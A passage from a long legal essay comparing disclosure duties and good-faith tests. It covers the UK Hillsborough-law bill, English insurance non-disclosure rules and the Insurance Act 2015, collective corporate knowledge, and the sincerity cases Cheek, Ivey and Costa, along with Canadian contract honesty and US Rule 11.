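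The bill deals with two weaknesses of Rule 56. Officials who receive a direction must point out information that is likely to be especially significant, and correct errors and omissions in what they have already provided. An authority that handed over 10,000 pages without mentioning the crucial one would breach the duty. The head of an inquiry can also tell people not to notify the inquiry, or limit the notices to certain groups. The ministry says, for example, that notices from every public body with relevant information could have overwhelmed the Covid-19 inquiry.

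Failing to comply is a crime only if the person has a guilty state of mind, and the state of mind required depends on whether the inquiry has issued a direction. Suppose a police officer has a radio log that contradicts her force's account of a disaster. If it never occurs to her that the log matters, she commits no offense by keeping quiet. If she suspects that it matters but cannot be bothered to report it, she is reckless. Before the inquiry directs her to produce the log, she commits an offense only if she stays silent in order to impede the inquiry. After the direction, recklessness is enough. This difference seems sensible, because someone who has received a specific request has much less excuse for indifference. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

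A separate offense of misleading the public, with the same maximum sentence, combines subjective and objective tests. Prosecutors must show that the official intended to mislead the public or was reckless about doing so. They must also show that the official knew, *or ought to have known*, that the act was seriously improper. To count as seriously improper, an act must:

- involve significant or repeated dishonesty on a matter of significant public concern;
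- cause harm, or have the potential to;
- depart significantly from the proper exercise of the official's functions;
- seem seriously improper to a reasonable person who considers all the circumstances.

The ministry's examples include a hospital chief executive who tells staff to lie to the press about a major incident. A minister's unprepared remark in an interview would be less likely to qualify than a formal written statement.

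If officials point to facts that suggest a reasonable excuse, prosecutors must disprove the excuse beyond reasonable doubt. But officials who say the deception was necessary for intelligence work, or for military operations on active service, must prove that it was, which puts the burden on the people with access to the secret facts.

### Objections and progress

Some critics want the bill to cover more people. The offense of misleading the public applies to ministers, but not to members of Parliament acting in that capacity. Baroness Jones, a Green Party peer, questioned this exemption in a debate she called in February 2026. In *My QSD on Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026), Jones describes the offense as far more consequential than the better-known duty of candour. To justify a similar exemption from the bill's requirement to adopt an ethical code, the ministry cites Parliament's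 power to regulate its own affairs.

The Public Law Project asked in *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026) for the duty to cover ombudsman investigations, which look into complaints about public bodies. Vaz says in *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)* that the government plans to extend the duty to important ombudsman cases, police misconduct and serious healthcare incidents.

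The most heated argument was about the intelligence services. Parallel Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2025) records an MP quoting a lawyer for families bereaved by the Manchester Arena bombing, who said that MI5, the domestic security service, had given the inquiry a false account. The dispute delayed the bill until the government agreed to cover the services through a secure process. The head of the service, rather than individual officers, will have to notify an inquiry. Officers who receive a direction must pass secret information to the head, who then gives it to the inquiry or asks for restrictions on its release.

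This arrangement could create the problem that arose at Glaxo, where the person who owed the duty did not know the secret, because a service chief cannot report what staff have not disclosed. To prevent this, the bill would require the chief to set up procedures that oblige staff to report relevant information. Whether this works will depend on staff, who may have their own reasons to stay silent.

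Enforcement against public officials is also less certain than in patent law, where an accused infringer can save millions by exposing a lie. Bereaved families have a strong motive to expose official lies but have often lacked the money to do so. The bill would give them free legal representation at inquests involving public authorities, but they would still depend largely on public prosecutors to bring criminal charges.

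The House of Commons approved the bill unanimously on July 14, 2026, and Lawless expected the House of Lords to follow within weeks. But the Lords held their first main debate on September 1, and the bill was still before them on November 26, with a current text dated October 21, according to UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026). No court has yet had to decide, under the new duty, what an official knew.

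## Insurance: adding a duty to search

A British business that buys insurance must tell the insurer what it knows about the risk and what a reasonable search would have revealed. By contrast, American patent applicants do not have to search for prior art, and the Hillsborough bill would not make British officials search their records speculatively. Parliament put the insurance duty to search into statute in 2015. For nearly 250 years before that, a customer could lose as much cover for an honest omission as for fraud.

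### A fort in Sumatra

Lawyers call insurance a contract of utmost good faith, meaning that each side must volunteer important facts that the other lacks. English courts trace this duty to a dispute over Fort Marlborough, an East India Company trading post in Sumatra. Pearson's *Carter v Boehm* describes how Roger Carter, who ran the post, wrote to his brother in London in September 1759 asking him to insure Carter's private goods against enemy attack. The same ship carried a letter in which Carter warned the company's secret committee that the fort could not hold out against the French. Another letter on board reported that the French had considered attacking the fort the year before.

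Charles Boehm, the underwriter, saw neither letter. On May 9, 1760, he insured Carter for £10,000. The French had captured the fort in April, but the voyage to London took at least six months, so neither side knew. Boehm refused to pay because Carter had not disclosed the letters. A jury of merchants found for Carter, and in 1766 Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, let the verdict stand.

*The History of Insurance* reprints much of Mansfield's judgment. He reasoned that the facts needed to estimate a risk "lie most commonly in the knowledge of the insured only", so the underwriter has to trust the customer. A customer who fails to disclose such a fact, even by mistake, loses the policy, because the underwriter then carries a different risk from the one he agreed to. The duty also bound underwriters, so one who insured a ship's voyage while privately knowing that the ship had arrived would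 have to return the premium.

Carter won because the duty did not cover matters open to both sides, about which either could be "innocently silent." His lawyers argued that every merchant in London knew the fort was weak. Mansfield thought Boehm could judge the chance of a French attack better than Carter, the fort's governor, whose news was months old.

### Losing everything over an honest mistake

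Parliament wrote the duty into the Marine Insurance Act 1906, and judges applied the same principles to other kinds of insurance. Customers had to disclose every material circumstance that they knew, or ought to have known in the ordinary course of business. If they left one out, the insurer's main sanction was to "avoid" the policy, which means treating it as if it had never existed and refusing every claim. *Insurance Law* explains that the insurer could do this without showing fraudulent intent.

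Suppose a factory owner forgets to mention a small fire that would have raised the £10,000 premium by £100. A flood later causes £300,000 of damage. The insurer could refuse the whole claim, although the fire had nothing to do with the flood. The *Insurance Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* attribute such rules to a wish to protect a fledgling insurance industry from its customers.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, softened the rule slightly in *Pan Atlantic v. Pine Top* (1994). Pan Atlantic, itself an insurer, had bought cover from Pine Top against its own losses. According to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Pan Atlantic Insurance Co Ltd v Pine Top Insurance Co*, Pan Atlantic had reported claims of $235,768 for 1981 when the true figure was $468,168. It conceded an inadvertent omission, so Pine Top's lawyers did not have to prove one. An earlier decision had treated a fact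 as material if a prudent underwriter might merely have wanted to know it. *Recent Developments in Materiality Test of Insurance Contracts* (1995) criticizes the Lords for keeping that broad test but welcomes their second requirement, inducement, which means the insurer must also show that the omission led it to agree to the contract on those terms. Even with this requirement, Pine Top could avoid the policy.

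Materiality is an objective test about a hypothetical prudent insurer, while inducement depends on what the actual insurer would have done, so here the insurer has the private knowledge. An underwriter testifying after a large claim has an obvious reason to remember being strict, so a court may want to see how the same underwriter treated similar customers.

Businesses continued to complain. *Insurance Contract Law* (2014), a report by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, the official bodies that propose law reforms, cites a 2010 survey by Airmic, an association of corporate risk managers. In the previous five years, insurers had raised non-disclosure against 31% of the participants, and 5% had been involved in litigation over it. Mactavish, an advisory firm, interviewed about 400 large organizations in 2012 and 2013. Around 40% had recently made a significant claim, and 45% of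 those claims led to disputes, which took almost three years on average to resolve. Both sets of figures come from policyholders' own accounts. Non-disclosure ranked only fourth among the grounds for dispute in Mactavish's interviews, so a better disclosure rule could not have prevented most of the disputes.

The commissions thought the old law also hurt insurers who treated customers well. Many insurers said they did not use the excuses the law offered, but customers cannot tell in advance which insurers will use them. The commissions compared this with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. Half the cars are good, and their owners will not sell for less than $2,000. Buyers would pay $2,400 for a good car and $1,200 for a bad one, but they cannot tell them apart, so they offer $1,800. The owners of good cars withdraw, although buyers would have paid their price if they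 had known the cars were good. Insurance customers who cannot identify reliable insurers likewise tend to buy the cheapest policy. They could ask for better terms in writing, but an insurer may then suspect that they are planning a dubious claim.

### Consumers answer questions

Parliament reformed consumer insurance first. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Consumer Insurance Law* reported that most consumers did not know they had to volunteer information. Even those who did usually had little idea what an insurer would consider relevant. The Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012, which came into force in April 2013, abolished the duty to volunteer information. Consumers must instead take reasonable care to answer the insurer's questions accurately.

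Someone with a heart murmur therefore need not mention it to a travel insurer that asks nothing about health. Asking also makes knowledge easier to prove. Under the Act, if the insurer asked a clear and specific question about a matter, courts presume the consumer knew it was relevant unless the consumer shows otherwise. Vacca had considered using direct questions in a similar way to reveal an inventor's best mode.

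This approach suits products like car and travel insurance because insurers sell so many similar policies that they can learn which questions matter. It works less well for a chemical plant, where only the customer may know that there is something to ask about. Parliament kept the duty on businesses to volunteer information but defined it more carefully.

### What a business knows, and what it ought to know

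Since August 12, 2016, the Insurance Act 2015 has required a business to give the insurer a "fair presentation of the risk" before buying cover. The business must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or failing that, enough information to alert a prudent insurer that it needs to ask more. It must also present the information in a reasonably clear and accessible way, so a business could breach the duty by hiding a damaging report among thousands of pages.

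The Act keeps the limit on disclosure that let Carter win. Unless the insurer asks, a business need not disclose what the insurer knows or ought to know, what is common knowledge, or what an insurer in that line of business would be expected to know.

It is harder to say what a company knows than what a person knows. When the commissions consulted on reform in 2012, they asked whether a complex international organization could reasonably be expected to know everything that every employee knows (Wired-Gov, *Reforming the duty of disclosure in business insurance*, 2012). Parliament chose to count the actual knowledge of only two groups. One is senior management, defined as the people who play significant roles in deciding how the business manages or organizes its activities. The other is the people who arrange its insurance, including outside brokers.

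The knowledge of these people includes wilful blindness, for which the Act requires only suspicion, a lower threshold than in the fryer case.

A company could still benefit if bad news never reached its managers, so the Act adds a duty to search. A business ought to know whatever "should reasonably have been revealed by a reasonable search" of the information available to it, including information held anywhere in the organization or by outsiders such as its agents. Suppose a warehouse foreman knows that the sprinklers have failed but has not told the managers. The foreman belongs to neither group, so the company does not actually know of the failure. But if a reasonable search would have included asking the foreman, the company ought to know, and must tell the insurer.

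A rule like the Insurance Act's would have defeated Glaxo's defense in the best mode case, because it would have counted what the officials handling the patent application knew.

The duty to search seems to cover only information that somebody already has. For example, the Act does not expressly require a business to commission a new survey of an old roof. An owner who fears the result therefore still has some reason not to order one, as with any duty limited to known facts. However, an owner with a definite suspicion risks being found wilfully blind.

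### Paying part of the claim

The Act also replaced the single drastic remedy with several. The insurer must first prove inducement by showing that it would have refused the business or insisted on different terms if the customer had made a fair presentation. The remedy then depends on the customer's state of mind and what the insurer would have done.

| Customer's breach | If properly informed, the insurer would have... | Remedy |
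|---|---|---|
| Deliberate or reckless | refused cover or changed the terms | The insurer can avoid the policy and keep the premium |
| Neither | refused cover | The insurer can avoid the policy but must return the premium |
| Neither | added conditions or exclusions | The insurer can treat the policy as containing them |
| Neither | charged a higher premium | The insurer can reduce the claim in proportion |

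The insurer has to prove that a breach was deliberate or reckless, meaning that the customer knew it was breaking the duty or did not care. For a higher premium, the formula is:

share of the claim paid = premium actually charged / premium the insurer would have charged

If the insurer charged £10,000 but would have charged £15,000, it pays two thirds of the claim, so a business with £300,000 of damage receives £200,000. The factory owner who forgot the small fire would receive 10,000/10,100 of the claim, or about £297,000, instead of nothing.

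The reduction gives the customer as much cover as the premium would have bought at the proper price. This is fair for honest mistakes but would do little to deter deliberate concealment. Suppose a business has a 5% chance of a £300,000 loss, and the correct premium equals the expected payout, £15,000. The business hides a bad fact and pays only £10,000. If the insurer always discovered the omission after a loss and paid two thirds of the claim, the expected payout would be 5% of £200,000, also £10,000, so the business would neither gain nor lose by hiding the fact. If the insurer discovered only half of such omissions, the expected payout would rise to £12,500, and the business would gain £2,500 on average. Dye found the same weakness in damages that only return an overpayment.

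Avoiding the policy is a stronger deterrent. If the insurer still discovers half the omissions but pays nothing in those cases, the expected payout falls to £7,500, and the business loses £2,500 by concealing. With these numbers, though, the business loses money on average only if the insurer proves a deliberate or reckless breach in more than half of the cases it discovers. Businesses that buy insurance because they dislike risk will be somewhat more cautious than this calculation suggests.

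### The director who decided nothing

The Court of Appeal examined these rules in a case about the *Win Win*, a bulk carrier owned by Delos. In February 2019 the ship anchored just inside Indonesian waters, near Singapore. Hundreds of ships had waited there over the years without trouble, but Indonesia's navy had just begun arresting ships for anchoring there without permission. It detained the *Win Win* for almost eleven months. Under the policy, six months' detention counted as a total loss, for which the insurers had agreed to pay $37.5 million.

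The insurers refused to pay, partly because Delos had not disclosed a criminal case in Greece. In March 2018, about three months before Delos renewed the policy, prosecutors had charged Delos's sole director with belonging to an organized crime group involved in drug trafficking. He denied the charges, and the court heard that they had since been dropped. The insurers argued that Delos should have told them about the charges, but never argued that he was guilty.

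Males (2025), in *Delos Shipholding SA & Ors v Allianz Global Corporate and Speciality SE*, explained that the director's knowledge was not the company's because he made no decisions and so was not part of senior management. The director was a maritime lawyer who served as a nominee. He had extensive formal powers, but he signed what the Moundreas family, who controlled the shipping group, told him to sign. Nikolaos and Georgios Moundreas were part of senior management because they made the decisions, and a person can belong to a company's senior management without holding any formal position in it. Neither they nor the group's insurance manager knew about the charges.

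The insurers then argued that a reasonable search would have included asking the director whether he knew of anything that might affect the risk. The trial judge thought this would have seemed pointless, because he had nothing to do with running or insuring the ship. Males agreed that she was entitled to reach that conclusion. He also considered it relevant that the insurers had no evidence of other Greek shipping groups asking their nominee directors such questions. Industry practice is a sensible guide to what is reasonable, but relying on it could let a whole industry keep the standard low by never asking.

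The form of the question mattered too. The judge found that the director would have revealed the charges if asked directly about criminal proceedings. It was much less clear that he would have mentioned them in reply to a general question, because he did not think they were relevant to his role.

The court left open what happens when a company asks the right person and gets a false answer. The Act refers to what a search "should reasonably have" revealed, so the company might be responsible for the hidden fact even though it did everything required. Males thought this result might seem unfair and contrary to the Act's purpose, but he did not have to decide the point.

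Males also discussed what would have followed if Delos had breached its duty. The judge had found that the insurers would have charged the same premium but required Delos to replace the director. Because Delos would have agreed, she thought the insurers had no remedy. Males doubted this. The Act allows insurers to treat the missing condition as part of the policy, but does not require courts to assume that the customer complied with it. On his view, which was not a binding ruling, Delos could have lost the whole $37.5 million even though disclosure would not have changed the premium. The proportionate remedies can therefore still defeat an entire claim when the insurer would have imposed a condition.

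Duncan Cotterill's *UK Court of Appeal rules on fair presentation* describes the decision as the first detailed appellate discussion of knowledge under the Act. It predicts that the decision will guide courts in New Zealand, where a 2024 statute borrows heavily from the British one. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Win Win* notes that few cases under the Act have reached judgment. The small number of judgments does not by itself show that disputes have become rarer, because insurers and customers can settle in private.

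### Adding up what employees know

American courts have sometimes attributed far more knowledge to companies. In *United States v. Bank of New England*, Bownes (1987) upheld the bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. Federal rules required banks to report any cash transaction above $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in a single bundle of cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena.

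The crime required a wilful violation, so prosecutors had to prove that the bank knew about the reporting rule. The trial judge told jurors that the bank's knowledge was the total of what all its employees knew in the course of their work. Under this collective knowledge doctrine, if one employee knew one part of the rule, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that the doctrine would allow jurors to convict a company merely for having a poor communications network.

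Bownes replied that large companies divide knowledge among their employees, and that a company should not escape liability because no single person had combined that knowledge. Otherwise companies could gain by keeping employees ignorant of one another's work. But collective knowledge was not enough to convict the bank. Jurors also had to find either that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations.

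The case is weak evidence that the doctrine was needed. In an internal memo, the bank had told branch managers and head tellers to report multiple transactions that added up to more than $10,000 in a day. A former teller testified that a head teller knew McDonough's withdrawals had to be reported and once chose not to file because he was "a good customer". If jurors believed this, they could have concluded that the bank knew through a single employee. But they acquitted McDonough and the two head tellers on trial, so it is unclear which theory they relied on to convict the bank.

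A more basic objection is that separate pieces of information may mean little until someone combines them. Suppose one employee knows that a factory's sprinklers are off at night, and another knows that the night shift stores solvent there. Neither has reason to suspect a serious fire risk. Calling this the company's knowledge treats a failure to communicate as if somebody had understood the danger and ignored it. The same difficulty arises if different parts of an AI system hold different pieces of information. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected the doctrine under the False Claims Act, in a case against the contractor Science Applications International Corporation. It held that adding up employees' innocent knowledge would make companies liable for a loose kind of constructive knowledge, which the Act did not allow.

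Under the Insurance Act, the company running the factory ought to have known about the danger if a reasonable search would have brought the two facts together. Its insurer may then reduce the claim. A badly organized company can therefore lose money for failing to ask its employees, and a court doesn't have to find that it was dishonest.

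## Good faith: when a sincere belief excuses

The duty to disclose in insurance law is known as a duty of utmost good faith, yet under the old rules a customer could break it by honestly forgetting something. In other fields, good faith can be a complete excuse. Lawyers use "good faith" to mean either sincere belief, which courts judge by a subjective test, or fair conduct, which they judge by an objective one. Someone who is sincere can still treat other people unfairly, so the outcome of a dispute may depend on which meaning the court chooses.

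### The pilot who said wages were not income

The US Supreme Court's *Cheek v. United States* (1991) shows how far sincerity alone can excuse a defendant. John Cheek, an airline pilot, stopped filing proper tax returns after 1979. He claimed as many as 60 withholding allowances, which reduce the tax an employer deducts from pay, and later declared himself exempt. He had attended seminars run by a group that considered the federal tax system unconstitutional. Prosecutors charged him with wilfully failing to file returns and wilfully trying to evade tax. Cheek admitted that he had not filed but said he sincerely believed he was acting lawfully.

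Ignorance of the law is usually no defense to a crime. Federal tax crimes are an exception because the tax code is so complicated. They must be committed "wilfully", which means intentionally violating a *known* legal duty, so prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew about the duty.

The jurors twice told the trial judge they could not agree whether Cheek had "honestly & reasonably" believed he owed nothing. The judge then instructed them that an honest but unreasonable belief was no defense, and about two hours later they convicted Cheek. At least two jurors wrote notes saying he was sincere. The judge seems to have agreed. According to a US Supreme Court transcript, Cheek's lawyer quoted the judge as saying before sentencing that the beliefs were "honestly held, although I believe foolishly held."

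The Supreme Court set the conviction aside because of that instruction. Justice Byron White reasoned that nobody can know of a duty while believing it does not exist. If Cheek truly thought the tax code did not treat wages as income, he had not acted wilfully, however absurd the belief. Its absurdity still mattered as evidence, as it later did in SuperValu's case. The more unreasonable a claimed belief is, the more likely jurors are to decide that the defendant understood the law and merely disliked it. Other evidence against Cheek was that a lawyer had told him in 1980 or 1981 that courts rejected the argument about wages, and that judges had rejected many of his arguments in four civil cases.

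White refused to extend the excuse to a belief that the tax laws were unconstitutional, because someone who holds that belief has studied the law and decided that it is invalid. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that people who think a law is void don't think it imposes any duty on them, so they also lack the required knowledge. His logic seems right. White's distinction makes more sense as a judgment about conduct, because Cheek could have tested his theory lawfully by paying the tax, asking for a refund and going to court, and he would not accept the answer.

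Justice Harry Blackmun feared that the ruling would encourage taxpayers to cling to frivolous theories in the hope of convincing a jury that they were sincere. At least two jurors and the judge at Cheek's first trial thought he was sincere, but the jury at his retrial did not, and the judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. This disagreement makes Blackmun's worry harder to dismiss. The excuse applies only to the criminal charge, so a sincere tax protester still owes the tax and may owe civil penalties.

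### Pure hearts and empty heads

American commercial law used to rely on sincerity too. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states have adopted for sales, checks and other business dealings, originally defined good faith as "honesty in fact" and required only merchants selling goods to also observe reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. *Official Comments to Article 1*, by ALI and NCCUSL, the two bodies behind the code, describes how later amendments extended this two-part test to nearly every kind of transaction the code covers. The main exception is letters of credit, under which a bank promises to pay when someone presents the right documents. Honesty alone is still enough for these, presumably because the bank's promise is worth less if people can argue about whether its conduct was fair.

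*Maine Family Federal Credit Union v. Sun Life Assurance Company of Canada* (Saufley, 1999) describes a dispute in which the change mattered. After Elden Guerrette died, the insurer Sun Life issued checks for $40,759.35 to each of his three children. Sun Life's agent and an associate, Paul Richard, tricked them into signing the checks over for a supposed investment. Richard deposited the checks at his credit union, which let him use the money immediately. The Guerrettes had second thoughts, and Sun Life stopped payment the next day. By the time the credit union learned of the stop-payment order, Richard had withdrawn everything. The credit union recovered almost $80,000 from him but was still $42,366.56 short.

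The credit union could demand payment despite the fraud if it was a "holder in due course", meaning it had given value for the checks in good faith and without notice of any problem. Because it knew nothing about the fraud, it would have qualified under the old definition, which critics called the "pure heart and empty head" standard. Under the new definition, a jury found that it had not acted in good faith, and Maine's highest court let the finding stand.

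The credit union had followed its own policy, which a federal regulator had approved, and an expert testified that most credit unions in Maine did much the same. Its opponents said it should have investigated such large out-of-state checks or held the funds for a few days. Saufley explained that following industry practice is not enough if the practice is not reasonably designed to produce fair dealing. This makes it harder for an industry to protect itself by keeping its standards low, a risk in the English court's approach to nominee directors in the *Win Win* case.

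The new test has its own difficulty. The code's drafters insist that fair dealing concerns the fairness of conduct and is different from taking care, so a careless bank can still act in good faith. Saufley conceded that this distinction is hard to apply or to explain to a jury. Giving customers quick access to their money looks fair to the customers, and the complaint against the credit union sounds much more like a complaint about carelessness. (The credit union did not lose everything. The court also held that Sun Life could not use the fraud on the Guerrettes as its own defense, and set aside the judgment in the insurer's favor.)

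The objective part of the test is easier to prove. CALI's *CON26P Good Faith*, a lesson for law students, notes that subjective dishonesty is hard to prove without documents. But to show that a bank fell below reasonable commercial standards, a customer can call another banker to testify about what a reasonable bank would have done.

### Ivey and the two-step test for dishonesty

English courts use both kinds of test to decide whether someone was dishonest, but apply them to different questions. The leading case concerns Phil Ivey, a professional gambler who won £7.7 million playing the card game Punto Banco at Crockfords, a London casino. The patterns on the backs of the cards were not quite symmetrical. Ivey pretended to be superstitious and got the croupier to turn certain cards around, so that he could later tell whether the next card was high or low. The casino refused to pay, and Ivey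 sued. He testified that he did not regard what he had done as cheating, and the trial judge believed him.

The UK Supreme Court ruled against Ivey in *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017), holding that he had cheated regardless of what he believed, because he had taken active steps to fix the deck in a game of pure chance. The justices then used the case to replace the test for dishonesty that criminal courts had applied since 1982.

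Under the old test, set in 1982, jurors decided whether the conduct was dishonest by the standards of ordinary people, and then whether the defendant must have realized that ordinary people would think so. Because of the second question, the more warped a defendant's standards were, the better the chance of an acquittal. The court discussed Gilks, a gambler whom a bookmaker had overpaid by mistake. Gilks said it would be wrong to keep a grocer's money but not a bookmaker's. A jury had convicted him in the 1970s, but the justices thought that someone who sincerely held such views would have to be acquitted under the 1982 test.

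The new test also has two steps. The court first finds out what the person actually knew or believed about the facts. The belief need not be reasonable, although the court is less likely to accept that the person held an unreasonable one. The court then decides whether the conduct, given that belief, was honest by the standards of ordinary decent people. The person's own opinion of whether it was honest does not count.

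Suppose a visitor from a country with free public transport rides a London bus without paying, believing that the bus is free. Ordinary people would not call someone with that belief dishonest, so the visitor's sincere mistake about the facts is an excuse. Gilks knew that the money was not his, and his sincere mistake about how honest people behave does not excuse him.

Ivey's sincerity therefore could not help him. The trial judge had found only that he was stating his opinion truthfully, and a person can truthfully state a dishonest opinion. The court did not strictly need to decide this, because Ivey had already lost on cheating, but the Court of Appeal adopted the new test for criminal trials in 2020.

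### The director who thought they would thank him

In July 2026, in *Saxon Woods Investments Limited and others v Costa*, the same court considered a director who deceived his colleagues because he sincerely believed it was for their own good. Briggs (2026) gave the judgment, and the other four justices agreed.

Spring Media Investments owned a group that did creative work for fashion and beauty brands. In 2016 the company and its shareholders agreed to work together in good faith towards selling the business by the end of 2019. If they had not sold it, the board was to hire an investment bank to arrange a sale. The board left the sale process entirely to its chairman, Francesco Costa, who had a substantial indirect stake in the company.

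Costa thought that a later sale would earn everyone much more money. The trial judge said that a firm offer of $100 million in late 2019 would have been "almost the worst possible outcome" for Costa. He kept all but one of the other directors and shareholders out of the process and aggressively rebuffed directors who asked about it. He used delaying tactics, gave the company's advisers instructions that did not aim at a sale in 2019, and let the board think that the company was keeping to the agreement. The year ended without a sale, and the pandemic then ended any prospect of a good one.

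Saxon Woods, which held 22.33% of the shares, asked the court to make Costa buy them at their 2019 value. The trial judge found that Costa had treated Saxon Woods unfairly but had not broken his duty as a director, because he sincerely believed he was acting in the company's interests. The judge summed up his attitude as "they will thank me in the long run". He made the buyout conditional on a later hearing finding that a proper sale process would have produced an offer above $75 million, net of debt. The Court of Appeal found that Costa had been dishonest under the *Ivey* test and removed the condition. Costa appealed to the Supreme Court.

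Costa's argument rested on the wording of section 172 of the Companies Act 2006, which tells directors to do whatever they consider, "in good faith", most likely to make the company succeed. He read "in good faith" as describing only how the director considers the matter. English courts have long refused to overrule a director's genuine business judgment merely because they disagree with it. On Costa's reading, a director who sincerely believed in a plan could lie to the rest of the board to carry it out.

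Briggs accepted that strict grammar might favor this reading but held that a director must *act* in good faith as well as think in good faith. He relied first on the older law that the Act was meant to codify. Judges had respected directors' views about what was good for the business, but they had never let trustees or directors decide whether their own conduct was loyal. He quoted a judge who in 1878 refused to "dive into the recesses of his mind" when a director claimed to have misapplied company money in good faith.

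The rest of the Act supported the same conclusion. It requires directors to follow the company's constitution, which normally gives the board as a whole the power to manage the company. A director who disagrees with the board must therefore tell the others and accept the majority's decision. Briggs also thought it incredible that the drafters had meant to allow what Costa did, since allowing it would bring "chaos and paralysis" to company boards.

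The historical argument is the weakest of these. Briggs found no earlier case about a lone director secretly working against the board's decision, and took this as a sign that nobody had thought such conduct defensible. The lack of cases could equally mean that the question was new. The official review that led to the Act also considered an explicit duty of honesty for directors and rejected it in 2000 because its effects were hard to predict. But the reviewers never discussed a case like Costa's, and Briggs found that their papers, taken as a whole, gave support to both sides.

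Costa's concealment mattered because a director owes loyalty to the company, and a company can learn and decide things only through people. Briggs called the other directors "the human manifestation of the Company", so Costa was hiding from the company whatever he hid from them. In the best mode case, by contrast, Glaxo gained from the inventor's ignorance because only the inventor's knowledge was legally relevant.

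Costa was free to believe in a later sale and to argue for it, and the board might have agreed if he had done so openly. Briggs thought directors could sometimes reconsider a plan even if changing it meant breaking a contract. He therefore declined to endorse the Court of Appeal's other reason for ruling against Costa, that the shareholders' agreement had settled what counted as success for the company.

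Briggs also thought the *Ivey* test was unnecessary here. Courts need it when the parties have no special relationship, as with theft between strangers. A director already owes a duty of loyalty, so the court can ask directly whether the conduct was loyal. Dishonesty is one kind of evidence that it was not.

The ruling still depends partly on what the director knew. The trial judge had found that Costa knew the company was not keeping to the agreement when he gave the board the opposite impression. A director who misinformed the board by mistake would be in a different position, although some of a fiduciary's other duties are strict. But it no longer matters whether the director meant well, which makes such cases easier to prove. A shareholder can use instructions to advisers and reports to the board to show that a director knew one thing and told the board another, without having to disprove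 the director's claim to have had everyone's interests at heart.

### Honest performance in Canada

Parties to an ordinary contract owe each other no loyalty and may pursue their own interests, but in Canada they must not lie to or otherwise knowingly mislead each other about matters directly linked to performing the contract. The Supreme Court of Canada established this duty in *Bhasin v. Hrynew* (2014). Harish Bhasin sold education savings plans for a company that secretly planned to merge his agency into a rival's. The company misled him when he asked about the plan, then used its right not to renew his contract, and he lost the value of his business. The court awarded him $87,000, but made clear that the duty of honesty is not a general duty to disclose.

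Misleading someone can be hard to distinguish from failing to tell them something, as *C.M. Callow Inc. v. Zollinger* (2020) showed. Callow's company cleared snow for a group of condominiums in Ottawa, whose managers could end the winter contract on ten days' notice. They decided in the spring of 2013 to end it but said nothing until September. Meanwhile they let Callow believe that a renewal was likely, and he did free extra work over the summer to encourage it. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled for him. The managers did not have to announce their decision early, but they could not knowingly leave him with a false impression that they had helped to create. Half-truths can mislead, and so can silence in some circumstances. Justice Suzanne Côté dissented, arguing that silence is not dishonest unless there is a duty to speak.

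Like the duty that Costa broke, the Canadian duty depends on knowledge but not on motive. The managers would have been blameless if they had not realized that Callow was being misled, but once they realized it, good intentions would not have excused them.

### Rule 11: replacing sincerity with inquiry

In 1983 the drafters of Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure replaced a test of sincerity with a test of reasonable inquiry, which allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. From 1938, a lawyer who signed a court paper certified that, to the best of their knowledge and belief, there was good ground for the claim. Courts punished only wilful violations, so a lawyer who sincerely believed in a hopeless case was safe. Judges hardly ever used the rule, and fewer than 25 reported cases had involved it by the mid-1970s.

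From August 1983, lawyers had to make a reasonable inquiry before signing court papers, and sincerity no longer excused those who had not. Judges who found a violation had to impose a sanction, often the other side's legal fees. The law professor Georgene Vairo counted nearly 700 reported decisions by the end of 1987. The increase in reported decisions is probably too large to be explained entirely by the rapid growth of legal databases, which also distorted the counts of inequitable conduct.

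When Cheek sued to recover taxes withheld from his wages in 1983 and 1984, a judge dismissed the case as frivolous and fined him $10,000 under the new Rule 11. An appeals court cut the fine to $5,000. His belief that wages were not income could have saved him from a criminal conviction if jurors thought it sincere, but sincerity did not excuse him from the civil fine.

The 1983 version created its own problems. Because a successful motion for sanctions could recover legal fees, lawyers had a reason to start disputes about each other's conduct. Dropping a doubtful claim could also look like admitting a violation, so the rule could discourage lawyers from correcting their mistakes. In a study of federal courts in and around Pennsylvania, judges granted about 47% of the motions against plaintiffs in civil rights cases, compared with about 8% of those against other plaintiffs. The numbers were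 small, but a plausible explanation is that people who accuse an employer or the police of discrimination, like shareholders in a fraud case, often cannot see the important documents before they sue, so even a diligent inquiry may turn up little.

However, about four in five judges surveyed by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, thought that Rule 11's overall effect was positive. The Center also found in 1991 that disputes over the rule arose in only about 2% to 3% of cases in five districts.

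In 1993 the drafters kept the objective test but softened the consequences. A party who wants sanctions must now show the motion to the other side and wait 21 days before filing it. If the other side withdraws the disputed paper in that time, the motion cannot be filed. Sanctions are now optional, and any fine normally goes to the court instead of the opponent.

Scalia protested that people could now file reckless claims with nothing to lose. Suppose, for example, that a groundless claim has a 50% chance of producing a $10,000 settlement and a 50% chance of drawing a $15,000 sanction. Under the 1983 rule, filing it loses $2,500 on average. If the lawyer can withdraw the claim for free whenever the other side objects, filing it gains $5,000 on average, before counting the cost of the lawyer's time.

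Judges who had worked under the softer rule did not report the surge in groundless suits that this arithmetic might suggest. The Federal Judicial Center surveyed 278 trial judges for a 2005 report, and 87% preferred the 1993 version while 5% wanted the 1983 version back. About 85% thought that groundless suits by plaintiffs with lawyers were at most a small problem. These are opinions, and a count of groundless suits under each version would be much better evidence. That count would have to include claims that lawyers withdrew within the 21 days, which usually leave no trace in the court's files.

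## Fiduciaries and prosecutors: disclosure rules that do not ask about belief

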